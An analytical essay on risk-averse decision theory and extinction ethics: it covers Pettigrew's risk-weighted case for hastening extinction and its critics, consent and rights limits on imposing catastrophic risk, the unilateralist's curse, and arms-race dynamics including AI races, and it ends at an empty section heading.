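A cautious person can use her probability estimates, which maximin would discard, and still give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility describes how to do this consistently.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, introduces the theory with a birdwatcher, Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has, and she thinks each equally likely. The gamble has the higher expected value, 50 species against 49. Yet it seems reasonable for her to take the sure 49, and the usual explanation, that she would enjoy each additional species less, doesn't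 apply to her.

### How the rule works

An option's score starts with the value of its worst outcome. Each step up the ranking of outcomes, from worst to best, adds the improvement in value multiplied by ρ(p), where p is the probability of reaching that step or a higher one. The function ρ represents the chooser's attitude to risk and rises from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1.

If ρ(p) = p, the score is the ordinary expected value. If ρ(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement adds only a quarter of that improvement to the score, so Sheila's gamble scores 25 and she takes the sure 49. If ρ were 0 for every probability below 1, only the worst outcome would count, as under maximin.

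With the worse outcome at −w, extinction at 0 and good survival at g, the score is

−w + ρ(1 − P(worse))·w + ρ(P(good))·g.

The second term is the step up from the worse outcome to extinction. An option includes this step whenever it avoids the worse outcome. The third term is the step up from extinction to good survival.

With ρ(p) = p² and the values used before (g = 10, w = 20), option A scores −20 + 0.99² × 20 + 0.95² × 10 = 8.63, and option B scores 8.03. A's lead grows from 0.3 to 0.59, mostly because squaring roughly doubles the effect of any small change in a probability near 1. The badness ratio at which A and B tie falls only from 0.5 to 0.49.

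### The break-even condition with risk aversion

As before, a risky option raises the chance of avoiding the worse outcome by δ and changes the chance of good survival by δ − ε. For small changes, ρ changes by its slope, ρ′, times the change in probability. The option is therefore better when

δ·ρ′(1 − P(worse))·w + (δ − ε)·ρ′(P(good))·g > 0.

Dividing by δ·ρ′(P(good))·g gives

ε/δ < 1 + r × ρ′(1 − P(worse))/ρ′(P(good)).

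This is the ordinary condition with a multiplier on r. For ρ(p) = p², the slope is 2p, so the multiplier is (1 − P(worse))/P(good). In the table, the worse outcome has a 1% chance and r is 2, so under expected value it would always be acceptable to add three points of extinction risk for each point of the worse outcome's risk averted.

| Chance of extinction | Chance of good survival | Multiplier on r | Extinction risk worth accepting per point averted |
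|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 96% | 1.03 | 3.1 points |
| 9% | 90% | 1.1 | 3.2 points |
| 69% | 30% | 3.3 | 7.6 points |
| 89% | 10% | 9.9 | 20.8 points |

Risk aversion matters most when a high chance of extinction already makes good survival unlikely. If instead tyranny had a 70% chance, good survival 30% and extinction practically none, the multiplier would be 1 and a risk-averse person would apply the ordinary condition. She would avoid tyranny only by reaching good survival, so both steps up would have the same probability and ρ would give them the same weight.

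For someone who accepts the 2022 tournament's forecasts of a 1% or 6% chance of extinction by 2100, the multiplier is at most about 1.07, so squaring the probabilities would hardly change their answer.

Risk aversion could change her value of r, though. An answer of 90% in the standard gamble gave an r of 9, but part of that answer may reflect caution. For a risk-averse person with ρ(p) = p², the same answer implies r = ρ(0.9)/(1 − ρ(0.9)) = 0.81/0.19, or about 4.3. With a 90% chance of good survival, accounting for her caution lowers the correct limit from 10 points of extinction risk per point of the worse outcome averted to 5.7. The multiplier outweighs the lower r only when extinction is much more likely.

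### A risk-averse case for hastening extinction

The three-outcome formula treats all good futures as one outcome with an average value, g. This averaging doesn't change an expected-value calculation, but it can mislead a risk-averse chooser. If most of g comes from a tiny chance of an extremely good future, she values the good futures at much less than g.

Pettigrew's argument depends on a chance of this kind. He addresses longtermists, who think securing a long and good future for humanity is among the most urgent things anyone can do. He imagines a donor who can keep their money or give it to one of two charities. The Happy Future Fund works to prevent extinction and improve later lives, while the Quiet End Foundation works towards a painless end to humanity. He measures value in years of extremely happy human life.

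| Outcome | Value | Probability without a donation |
|---|---|---|
| Long happy future: 10 billion people at a time for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long mediocre future, or a shorter happy one | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long miserable future: the same numbers of people, in unremitting pain | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donation to the Quiet End Foundation raises the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and a donation to the Happy Future Fund lowers it by the same amount. The other probabilities change in proportion. Because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, a donation to the Quiet End Foundation lowers the happy future's probability by 100 times as much. By expected value, that donation does as much harm as losing about a billion years of extremely happy life, and a donation to the Happy Future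 Fund does about as much good.

Pettigrew then uses ρ(p) = pᵏ, where a higher k means more aversion to risk. He reports that the ranking reverses for k above 1.5, with the Quiet End Foundation best and the Happy Future Fund worst. But with his numbers, the reversal happens at a slightly lower value, about k = 1.41.

The multiplier explains the reversal. The miserable future is the worst outcome, so its weight depends on the slope of ρ near 1, while the happy future's weight depends on the slope at one in 100,000. At k = 1.5, the first slope is about 316 times the second, which more than offsets the donation cutting the happy future 100 times as much as the miserable one. At k = 1.4, the ratio of slopes is exactly 100, so these two effects would balance, but the small loss from making the mediocre future less likely moves the turning point up to 1.41.

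A k of 1.5 isn't extreme. A birdwatcher with this attitude would be roughly indifferent between seeing 35 species for certain and a 50% chance of seeing 100. She would give the worse half of the possibilities 1.8 times as much weight as the better half. Mogensen (2024) reports in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that Buchak thinks it reasonable to give the worse half five times as much weight, though she considers that close to the limit of what is reasonable.

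At k = 1.5, humanity's future in this model has an expected value of about +10¹⁴ but a risk-weighted value of about −10¹². So the donor seeks extinction rather than accept the gamble of survival as a whole, even though she values most of the futures that survival could lead to.

Pettigrew tests the result by changing his assumptions. The Quiet End Foundation stays ahead whatever the initial probability of extinction, and whether the donation changes that probability by one in ten million or one in a hundred. He also considers a long happy future that contains great art and science, whose absence from the miserable future does not make it any worse. At k = 1.5 the result holds unless these goods multiply the happy future's value by more than about 2.5, and at k = 1.6 it holds even if they multiply it by 8. The result is less robust if both charities also spend money on making good futures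 more likely relative to the miserable one. At k = 1.5 a small improvement of this kind then puts the Happy Future Fund ahead, while at k = 2 even a large one does not.

The low probability of the happy future matters as much as any of these. Suppose an optimist gives it a 10% chance and the miserable future a 0.1% chance, which keeps the ratio at 100 to 1. The slopes then differ by much less, and the verdict changes only when k reaches about 3. At that level, a person gives the worse half of the possibilities seven times as much weight as the better half, which is beyond Buchak's rough limit. A moderately risk-averse longtermist can therefore resist the argument by assigning the best futures a higher probability, even if she raises the probability of the worst futures in proportion.

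Pettigrew says he doesn't know what conclusion to draw from the argument, and he does not advise anyone to fund extinction. Many readers will take the argument as a refutation of the longtermist's ethics.

### Reducing the later risk directly

*The Monist* published Pettigrew's article in 2024 together with a reply by Kacper Kowalczyk and Nikhil Venkatesh, *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*. They argue that even a very risk-averse person should look for ways to make a long future less miserable, such as working against permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming, before she tries to prevent that future. Whatever her attitude to risk, reducing the chance of a miserable future by a given amount is better if it raises the chance of a middling or happy future than if it raises the chance of extinction.

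In Pettigrew's model with k = 1.5, a measure that replaced misery with the mediocre future would need to remove only about 59% as much of the probability of misery to match the Quiet End Foundation, because it wouldn't also reduce the chance of the long happy future. This doesn't show that such a measure exists. Threats of misery may keep returning over a billion years, and someone would have to keep preventing them, whereas extinction would end them all.

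Kowalczyk and Venkatesh answer that working for extinction could itself make misery more likely. Voluntary extinction would require everyone to stop having children, with no accidents, and even Les Knight, the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, expects to fail for that reason. The realistic methods, such as nuclear weapons, biological weapons or runaway climate change, would leave the survivors in a worse world when they failed to kill everyone.

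In Pettigrew's model, even a tiny risk of this side effect is enough to change the result. At k = 1.5, the Quiet End Foundation loses its advantage if its work raises the probability of the long miserable future by more than about six in ten trillion. To keep the advantage, its work must be about 17 million times as likely to cause extinction as to cause lasting misery. It is hard to think of a real attempt to cause extinction that anyone could trust to meet that condition.

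The reply also identifies an odd consequence of risk-weighted expected utility. Suppose there is a 30% chance that civilizations everywhere become dystopias, worth −100 per planet, and a 70% chance that they all become utopias, worth 100. With ρ(p) = p², this gamble scores −2 for one planet, so humanity should prefer extinction. It can die out now, or wait for a technology that has an even chance of letting it also prevent civilization on a neighbouring planet, which faces the same gamble. Dying out now leaves the neighbour's gamble in place and scores −2. Waiting scores −15.5, even though it might stop that second gamble and humanity can still die out afterwards.

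This happens because waiting adds a middle outcome, in which both planets are empty. That outcome cuts the weight on the neighbour's utopia from 0.49 to 0.12, but the weight on its dystopia only from 0.51 to 0.28. The theory can therefore weaken the argument that humanity should survive now and decide later. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is a strong reason to reject the theory.

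Stefánsson's *Longtermism and social risk-taking* shows that a risk-averse person's decisions also depend on how many gambles she considers together. In his example, a treatment is equally likely to lower a patient's wellbeing by one unit or raise it by two. With ρ(p) = p², one such gamble scores −1 + 0.25 × 3 = −0.25, so a risk-averse planner rejects it. Two independent gambles together score −0.125, but three score +0.09. With 100 patients, the expected gain is 50 units and the chance of an overall loss is only 0.04%. Stefánsson concludes that planners who take a long view should accept many risks that look too dangerous on their own.

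Stefánsson's argument works for policies whose gains and losses can offset one another. It gives much less support to gambling with extinction or permanent tyranny, because either would end the series of policies before later gains could make up for the loss. He also assumes a fixed population size, which extinction would change.

### Whose attitude to risk should count

So far the donor has used her own attitude to risk. Pettigrew also argues for a stronger conclusion, that even someone who doesn't mind risk should choose as a risk-averse person would when her choice affects others. He imagines eight hikers roped together near a summit. The leader can't consult the others, and if she climbs on and falls, everyone will be badly hurt. All eight agree on the probabilities and on how good or bad each outcome would be, but five would go on and three, who are more cautious, would turn back. Pettigrew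 thinks the leader should turn back.

Buchak's own principle is stricter. When choosing for another person, we should use that person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Pettigrew thinks this goes too far, since a one-in-a-million chance that an acquaintance is extremely cautious shouldn't determine what we do for her. He also thinks a government may build nuclear power stations even if a few reasonable people find them too dangerous. He would average the attitudes of everyone affected only when a choice might cause harm, and would give extra weight to the cautious. Most people are risk-averse, and he expects future people to be too, so he thinks the average might well be cautious enough to favour the Quiet End Foundation.

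Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that other people's attitudes to risk should count at all, unless we are their elected representatives or legal proxies. On Buchak's theory, an attitude to risk is a person's judgement about how to pursue her goals under uncertainty. If it doesn't reflect what is good for her, it is unclear why someone promoting her interests should adopt it. They also see no principled reason to take the complaint "you were too reckless" more seriously than "you were too cautious". A duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent can explain the hikers case more simply. It would also explain why we may give someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash without knowing how she feels about risk.

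Another problem is that a choice can change who exists, and therefore whose attitudes to risk we should respect. Suppose a woman could have a child in her turbulent twenties who would be either very happy or very unhappy, and who would grow up cautious. Or she could wait and have a different child in her settled thirties, who would certainly be moderately content but would grow up to love risk. Either choice is wrong according to the attitude of the child she has, because the first child's caution favours waiting and the second child's love of risk favours the gamble.

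Pettigrew partly anticipated this difficulty. He suggests that if every population that might exist would be cautious enough to reject a gamble, we should reject it even though we don't know which population there will be. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that this condition is unlikely to hold, because every possible society would have to stay cautious for a billion years, and a society that had taken great risks and prospered might well come to like taking them.

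### Respecting each person or averaging everyone

Mogensen thinks that Pettigrew's averaging doesn't really respect people's attitudes to risk. We can combine the interests of a group in two ways. One, which Pettigrew uses, is to average their attitudes into a single ρ and apply it to the group's total welfare. The other is to work out how good the gamble is for each person, using her own ρ, and add up the results. The two methods give the same answer for people who maximize expected value and assign the same probabilities, but not for risk-averse people.

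In his example, someone draws one of 100 tickets to decide what two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, receive.

| Ticket | Policy E | Policy F |
|---|---|---|
| 1–89 | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok nothing | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok nothing |
| 90–99 | Afryea $5 million, Beom-seok $1 million | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok $5 million |
| 100 | Afryea nothing, Beom-seok $1 million | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok nothing |

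Suppose that $1 million is worth 1 to both Afryea and Beom-seok, that $5 million is worth 2, and that both have ρ(p) = p². For Afryea, policy F scores 1 and E scores 0.99, because F guarantees her the million. For Beom-seok, F scores 0.02 and E scores 0.012. Both therefore prefer F, but Pettigrew's method ranks the policies equally, because on every ticket they give the same pair of prizes and so produce the same total welfare.

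Buchak defends her principle by saying that we should take only risks that no one could reasonably reject. Mogensen argues that anyone persuaded by this should choose F. But a consequentialist, who cares only about how good outcomes are, has no reason to prefer F, since its outcomes are never better overall. The case for adopting other people's caution therefore seems to come from an ethics of respect for persons, which does not fit well with the utilitarianism that Pettigrew's argument assumes.

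In *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), Pettigrew replied to a draft of this criticism. He argues that utilitarianism specifies what is valuable but not what attitude to take to risk when pursuing it. In his view, we owe the people affected a justification for the risk attitude we choose, but not the same kind of justification for the final decision. If everyone complains that they preferred the other option, we can answer that each of them was thinking of their own welfare, while we were thinking of the total. He points out that utilitarians already face the same question about probabilities, because reasonable people with the same evidence can disagree about those too.

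The published version of Mogensen's paper responds that this defence would not satisfy Afryea and Beom-seok. Policy E does as well as F on total welfare under *any* attitude to risk, so choosing E shows no regard for theirs. And if utilitarianism doesn't favour any reasonable attitude over another, a duty to use the attitudes of the people affected must come from outside utilitarianism. Mogensen's argument is stronger, at least against a strict consequentialist. A utilitarian who also accepts some duty of respect could still use Pettigrew's method, but she would have to explain why that duty applies to the choice of ρ and not to the choice between E and F.

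Mogensen's preferred method, which starts from how good a gamble is for each person, breaks down when extinction is possible. To score a gamble for someone, we need to know her welfare in every outcome, and a future person has no welfare in an outcome where she never exists. Counting only people who are certain to exist would leave out nearly everyone in the long-run future. We could instead give non-existence a welfare of zero, but Mogensen doesn't find this credible, because he thinks a person who doesn't exist has no level of welfare, just as logic has no temperature.

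These objections don't affect Pettigrew's weaker conclusion, which concerns a donor who is risk-averse herself and decides by her own attitude to risk. She doesn't need to know what future people would think of the gamble. But the most cautious donor would have a reason to end humanity that less cautious people did not share, even if they all agreed about the probabilities and values.

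## Who may impose a risk of extinction on everyone

Compared with option B, option A adds three percentage points to the chance of extinction and takes two off the chance of tyranny. With a badness ratio of 2, meaning that tyranny is twice as bad as extinction, option A has the higher expected value. That doesn't settle whether a government or laboratory may choose it, since nearly all the people who might die would have had no part in the decision.

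The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* explains that in a utilitarian sum, a large enough advantage to one person can justify any disadvantage to another. Expected value reasoning therefore makes no moral distinction between taking a serious risk yourself and making somebody else take it for the same purpose.

### Consent and benefit

The philosopher Simon Knutsson, in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025), finds it especially troubling to risk great harm to people who have not agreed to it when the decision is made by someone else who stands to gain. An old hermit who swims alone despite the danger of drowning, by contrast, risks only his own life.

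Whether someone may impose a risk on others also depends on the purpose. A driver may speed a little to get an injured passenger to hospital and spare him chronic pain, even though this puts pedestrians in slightly more danger, but she may not do so to make somebody's pleasure more intense. Knutsson calls the second kind of gain a "pure benefit" because it doesn't reduce anything bad.

Many philosophers accept a right not to have others subject us to a risk of harm. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, warns that spelling out this right leads to notorious puzzles. Almost everything people do puts others at some risk, so a right without exceptions would forbid driving to work. Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, proposes that the right is overridden when the risk is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the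 advantage of each person who bears it. Road traffic might qualify, since most people who face its dangers also use the roads.

Option A has trouble meeting this condition. In the earlier comparison of moral theories, good survival was worth 40 to the average person now alive and the tyranny was worth −20. The tyranny is therefore half as bad for her as good survival is good, a ratio of 0.5, and A's benefit to her exactly cancels its harm. Someone who would find life under the regime half as good as a free life has a ratio of −0.5, so she should accept at most one point of extinction risk, and A adds three. If the tyranny would begin only after everyone now alive had died, but the danger of extinction was immediate, A would raise their chance of death without benefiting them. Other risks in the same system might compensate people for such a loss, but not those who had died in the extinction.

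Universal consent is impossible to get. Young children can't give it, and even if each of eight billion people had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance of at least one refusal would be 99.97%. Nobody can ask future people, including those who would live under the tyranny. But choosing B also exposes them to a 3% chance of tyranny without their consent, so if the lack of consent rules out A, it rules out B too.

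Different futures would contain different people. Knutsson points out that the victims of a terrible future would therefore never have had a chance at the happy lives in a wonderful one. Someone who gambles on a vast future risks extreme harm to some people for the benefit of others.

### Which measures against disaster are objectionable

Knutsson concludes from this that people should generally limit themselves to measures against extinction that also reduce the risk of severe suffering on a large scale, or at least don't increase it. He applies the same standard to efforts to fill the future with happy lives. A long-term effort to settle space does badly by this standard, while preventing great wars, improving political institutions and helping victims of aggression defend themselves do well. He also sees something selfish in a generation securing its own survival in a way that puts later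 people in greater danger.

Knutsson expects the main objection to work on s-risks to be that the effort would do more good elsewhere. He doesn't expect it to be that the work imposes risks irresponsibly, because such work needn't create new beings or pursue pure benefits. That seems right for preventing wars, but option A reduces one danger by making everyone's death more likely. It is hard to justify by Knutsson's criteria, though its purpose of preventing severe suffering counts in its favour.

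His rule is also less convincing against work to prevent extinction in the near future. Such work could save eight billion people from involuntary death, which is not a pure benefit. Knutsson says we should treat these deaths like any other mass death. The objection about pure benefits applies only to the happy lives that would come later. Knutsson doubts that positive value exists at all, though he says his analysis doesn't depend on this. Without the word "generally", his rule would forbid halving a 10% risk of extinction if doing so raised the risk of vast suffering by one in a billion.

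### Raising a risk and failing to lower one

If B is the existing policy, a government that switches to A raises the risk of extinction, while one that stays with B fails to lower the risk of tyranny. Many people think the first is worse. Suppose the harm a government imposes counts k times as much as the harm it fails to prevent. At a ratio of 2, A's benefit outweighs up to six points of added extinction risk. A adds three points, so A still passes if k is below 2.

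Knutsson gives a case where an omission hardly seems to impose a risk. Suppose an adult decides not to have a child who would have reduced some dangers to other people. It would be a stretch to say that the adult has exposed those people to the dangers. But an aeroplane inspector who skips a critical check has clearly done something wrong, because checking is her job. Governments have a duty to protect people, so they look more like the inspector. (Knutsson mentions that omissions may count for less, but doesn't rely on it.)

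The distinction also depends on which policy is already in place. If a country already has option A, such as a nuclear arsenal, then giving it up raises the risk of tyranny. Keeping the arsenal is more than a failure to lower the risk of extinction, though it might look like only that, because people have to maintain the missiles and stand ready to fire them.

### The right not to be killed

Some moral views forbid certain acts however good the results. According to *Deontological ethics* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011), Roman Catholic moral theology has traditionally held that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person. This ban clearly applies to a weapon that would kill everyone if a world regime took power, but less clearly to a dangerous experiment whose designers hope that nobody will die.

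Other philosophers accept threshold deontology, which Tyler Cook describes as the view that people may violate a constraint once the consequences of respecting it become bad enough. This view could permit breaking the ban when that is the only way to avoid a fate worse than death, but whether it does depends on where the threshold is.

Option A's three percentage points of added extinction risk amount to 240 million expected deaths among eight billion people. A tyranny over a population of that size that lasted 1,000 years would contain about 100 billion lives of 80 years each, so reducing the risk of tyranny by two percentage points prevents two billion expected lives under the regime, or about eight for each expected death. Assuming life under the regime is worse than death, A is permissible if sparing five people such a life is enough to override one person's right not to be killed, and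 impermissible if it takes a hundred.

With s-risks, a threshold offers almost no protection. The earlier example of an s-risk involved 10²⁵ person-years of severe suffering, or about 10²³ lives of 80 years. Even with a threshold of a hundred to one, reducing the probability of that outcome by two in ten trillion would justify 240 million expected deaths. Someone who finds that unacceptable needs an absolute ban, or a reason to ignore such small probabilities.

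A person can waive her own right not to be killed but not her neighbour's, so the risk isn't justified merely because the people who die could be the same people who would have suffered. Extinction might also kill people who would never have suffered. Of the three points A adds to the risk of extinction, a net one point comes from good survival, so if A did cause extinction, there would be roughly a one-in-three chance that humanity would otherwise have done well.

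Another kind of threshold applies to the probability of violating a right. A common proposal permits an act if its chance of violating a constraint is below some figure, but Tarsney objects in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* that any particular figure seems arbitrary. A limit of 5% would permit A's extra three percentage points of risk, and a limit of 1% would not. Schell's prohibition sets the limit at zero, which no policy can meet. A single limit also applies equally to a 3% chance of killing one person and a 3% chance of killing everyone.

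### The unilateralist's curse

So far we have assumed a single decision-maker. Suppose that ten parties could each take the risk alone, and that it isn't worth taking. If each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging that it is, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named the unilateralist's curse after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. In their model, all the parties want what is best for everyone and their errors are random, but the party with the most optimistic estimate decides what happens.

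One of their possible examples is close to the trade-off in this report. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that uranium could produce an explosive chain reaction. He decided to tell nobody because he thought the discovery threatened mankind, and other scientists may have kept quiet for the same reason. When war broke out, the danger of a German bomb changed his mind. He told colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and his co-authors think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak.

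The decision rule affects which mistake is likely. The last column of the table assumes that each party also has a 10% chance of rejecting a risk that is worth taking.

| Rule for ten parties | Chance of taking a risk not worth taking | Chance of refusing a risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may act alone | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| One party, chosen beforehand, decides | 10% | 10% |
| At least six must agree | 0.015% | 0.16% |
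| All ten must agree | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |

The last row shows the unilateralist's curse in reverse, where a single party can block an action worth taking. Bostrom and colleagues give vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example. Requiring universal consent has the same drawback on a far larger scale, since it gives everyone a veto.

The majority rule does so well partly because the parties' errors are independent. If all ten relied on the same report, they would all be right or wrong together, and each rule would have a 10% chance of either mistake.

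### Remedies and what they cost

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They suggest three ways to do this.

The parties can share their evidence and reasoning, but this takes time, they may not know who the others are, and the information may be dangerous, as Rotblat's was. People who have heard the same arguments often still disagree.

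Or each party can correct its own estimate by asking what it should believe if everyone else has judged the risk not worth taking. In one version of the model, a lone party should act on any positive estimate. With two parties, each should act only if its estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations of the error above zero, and with four, at least one standard deviation. The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* makes the related point that agents who allow for their own fallibility avoid the curse. But the correction requires knowing roughly how many other parties there are and how often they err, and few people could do the calculation.

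The third remedy is for the parties to let somebody else decide, even if they still disagree with the decision. They could follow existing law, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the group's bias towards acting. But laws and institutions can have their own biases. And when each country follows its own law, the most optimistic country still decides for the rest.

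Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their argument. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, even though most others who could have leaked them presumably thought it wrong to do so. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that the benefits of acting alone usually far exceed the harms, and adds the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse usefully corrected for it.

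Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, distinguishes the cases better. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on to the next stage, because later tests exist to catch the dangers. He thinks the curse matters most for small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. A gamble with extinction involves the first of these by definition, and no later stage could correct a mistake. Petrov acted independently to avoid a catastrophe, so his case doesn't count against caution here.

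The model also assumes that all the parties want the same thing, as a commenter on the forum post points out. In the trade-off between extinction and tyranny, the parties may agree on every probability and still have different badness ratios. The party with the highest ratio will then act first, and sharing evidence about the probabilities won't change its mind.

### What would make the decision legitimate

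In *Not all extinctions are equal*, Akova (2026) separates the value of extinction itself from the value of the process that leads to it. He judges the process by how much suffering it involves, whether people consented to it, whether anyone designed it, whether it is reversible, and whether the decision was legitimate. In one of his scenarios, a small group releases a gas that kills everyone instantly and painlessly. The process lacks consent and legitimacy even though nobody suffers.

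A government can have legitimacy without having its citizens' consent to a risk of extinction. If elected governments end up in a nuclear war they did not intend, they have some legitimacy, but their citizens never consented to extinction. Consent can also be incomplete. If the last few people on Earth volunteered for sterilization and a mistake in the programme killed them, they would have agreed to the end of humanity but not to their own deaths.

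Akova doesn't specify what makes a decision legitimate, but his distinctions suggest some requirements for a choice like A. Since unanimous consent is impossible, the decision would have to come from a body with authority over everyone at risk. No national government has that authority, because an electorate can't authorize its leaders to risk foreigners' lives. The public would also need to know how extinction might happen, because agreeing to a 3% chance of a painless end is different from agreeing to a 3% chance of nuclear war.

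Reversibility is harder to arrange. Extinction and stable tyranny are lasting by definition, but a policy can be easy or hard to withdraw. If A's extra three points of risk were spread evenly over a century, voters who changed their minds after ten years would have faced only about 0.3 points. If the whole risk came from a single experiment, changing their minds afterwards would not reduce it. Some threats, however, work only because nobody can withdraw them, so letting voters switch off a doomsday weapon would make it more legitimate but less of a deterrent.

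### Deciding democratically

Cremer and Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that choosing which of these risks to take "must be a democratic endeavour". They want citizens' assemblies to deliberate on policies and a wider public to approve them. Their first reason is that humanity's future belongs to everyone, so anyone who would exclude some people's views needs a compelling argument. Their second is that large, varied groups make fewer mistakes than small groups of experts. They cite theoretical work by Hong and Page in which a diverse group of problem-solvers was more accurate than a less diverse one, even when its members were individually less accurate.

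Their third reason is that voters can stop extreme measures. Cremer and Kemp warn that leaders may use fear of extinction to justify emergency powers. They point out that the nuclear threat led the United States to give one person the power to launch an attack. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died under governments with more emergency powers, after adjusting for the size of the disaster. This fits Caplan's warning that fear of a catastrophe can lead to tyranny.

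Some people doubt that the public would choose well. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge a common complaint that citizens are far too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Another commenter on the forum post about the unilateralist's curse cites research on public choice to argue that groups are generally bad at making rational decisions. The results on diversity only partly answer these doubts, because they concern problems with a correct answer, such as how likely a weapon is to go off by accident, and there may be no correct badness ratio for a diverse group to find.

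Holding a vote also requires deciding who may vote. Bostrom and colleagues first consider a vote among the parties able to act, who are at least easy to identify. But two out of three such parties could then overrule millions of people who would bear the consequences. Such a vote would also exclude anyone who had decided not to develop the technology because they thought it too dangerous. If everyone affected votes, a majority can still impose the risk on a minority. In the earlier example, where 60% of people would find life under the regime worse than death and 40% would find it worth living, the 60% could vote to risk the lives of the 40%.

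Most victims of a lasting tyranny or an s-risk would be future people or other minds, who can't vote. Cremer and Kemp expect voters to reject global catastrophes that might kill them, partly out of self-interest. That makes democracy a fairly good safeguard against a reckless decision to risk extinction. It is a much weaker safeguard against a tyranny that would begin in two hundred years, because today's voters would make the sacrifices needed to prevent it and other people would benefit. An assembly could appoint some members to speak for future people, but those members would have to guess whether future people would rather live under the tyranny or never be born.

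## When a rival's victory is the feared outcome: arms races and AI

When the worse outcome is a rival's victory, its probability depends partly on what the rival does, and the rival may fear our victory just as much. Suppose two countries are racing to develop a decisive weapon. Each values its own victory at 1, the other's at −0.5 and extinction at 0. If both work carefully, each has a 50% chance of winning. A country that cuts corners on safety works faster but might kill everyone. The probabilities in the table are invented.

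| Who cuts corners | First country wins | Second country wins | Extinction | Value to the first | Value to the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Only the first | 55% | 40% | 5% | 0.35 | 0.125 |
| Only the second | 40% | 55% | 5% | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| Both | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.225 | 0.225 |

If the second country is careful, the first gains 0.1 by cutting corners (0.35 instead of 0.25). If the second cuts corners, the first again gains 0.1 by doing the same (0.225 instead of 0.125). The second country faces the same payoffs, so in this prisoner's dilemma both cut corners and end up with 0.225, although both would have had 0.25 if both had been careful.

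Taken alone, each country's decision easily passes the break-even test. It adds five percentage points of extinction risk and lowers the risk of defeat by ten, and with r at 0.5 the limit on added extinction risk is 15 points. But the two decisions together add ten points of extinction risk and lower each country's risk of defeat by only five, so the limit is 7.5 points and the combined decisions fail the test. A government that uses the test in a race therefore has to estimate what δ will be after the rival responds.

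The dilemma exists only for some values of r. If each country valued the other's victory at more than 0.5 (an r below −0.5), neither would gain by cutting corners. If r is above 1, each prefers the reckless race to the careful one, because even a careful race has a negative expected value and extinction at least rules out defeat.

If the numbers measure moral value, the two countries can't both be right about whose victory would be good. A country that thought its rival was just as likely to have the better cause would value either victory at 0.25, and would no longer gain by cutting corners. But cutting corners would become worthwhile again if the country were more than about 56% sure that its own cause was better, and few governments are likely to be less sure than that.

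### Agreements to be careful

Suppose the two countries promise each other to work carefully, and each has some chance of discovering a breach in time to cut corners too. A cheater gets 0.35 if its rival discovers nothing and 0.225 otherwise. Keeping the promise is worth 0.25, so cheating is the better choice unless the chance of discovery is at least 80%.

The required chance of discovering a breach rises as each country fears the other's victory more. It is 50% if each country thinks the other's victory exactly as bad as extinction (r = 0), and 93% at r = 0.8. At r = 1, inspectors would have to discover every breach. Careful and reckless races are then both worth 0 to each country, so retaliation would not leave the cheater worse off.

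Yet fear of a rival is also a reason to want an agreement. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes this point about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task people can). If the danger is domination by a rival, cooperation that prevents domination also removes the danger. In the example, an agreement that stopped both countries from building the weapon would rule out defeat for as long as it held. The reckless race is worth 0.225 to each country at r = 0.5 but only 0.09 at r = 0.8, so the more fearful country should accept a less attractive peace, although fear also makes an agreement harder to keep.

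*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a verified pause in AI development between the United States and China, with inspectors counting chips and auditing data centres. It concludes that even with these inspections, such an agreement holds only while each country has time to respond to a secret advance by the other.

A country can also try to make its own victory less frightening. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States could reduce the danger of a preventive war this way. Its rivals would only have to believe that its restraint would last until they had caught up or gained some other advantage. In the example, a country that persuaded its rival to value the country's victory at 0.6 instead of −0.5 would remove the rival's reason to cut corners.

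### Racing to the precipice

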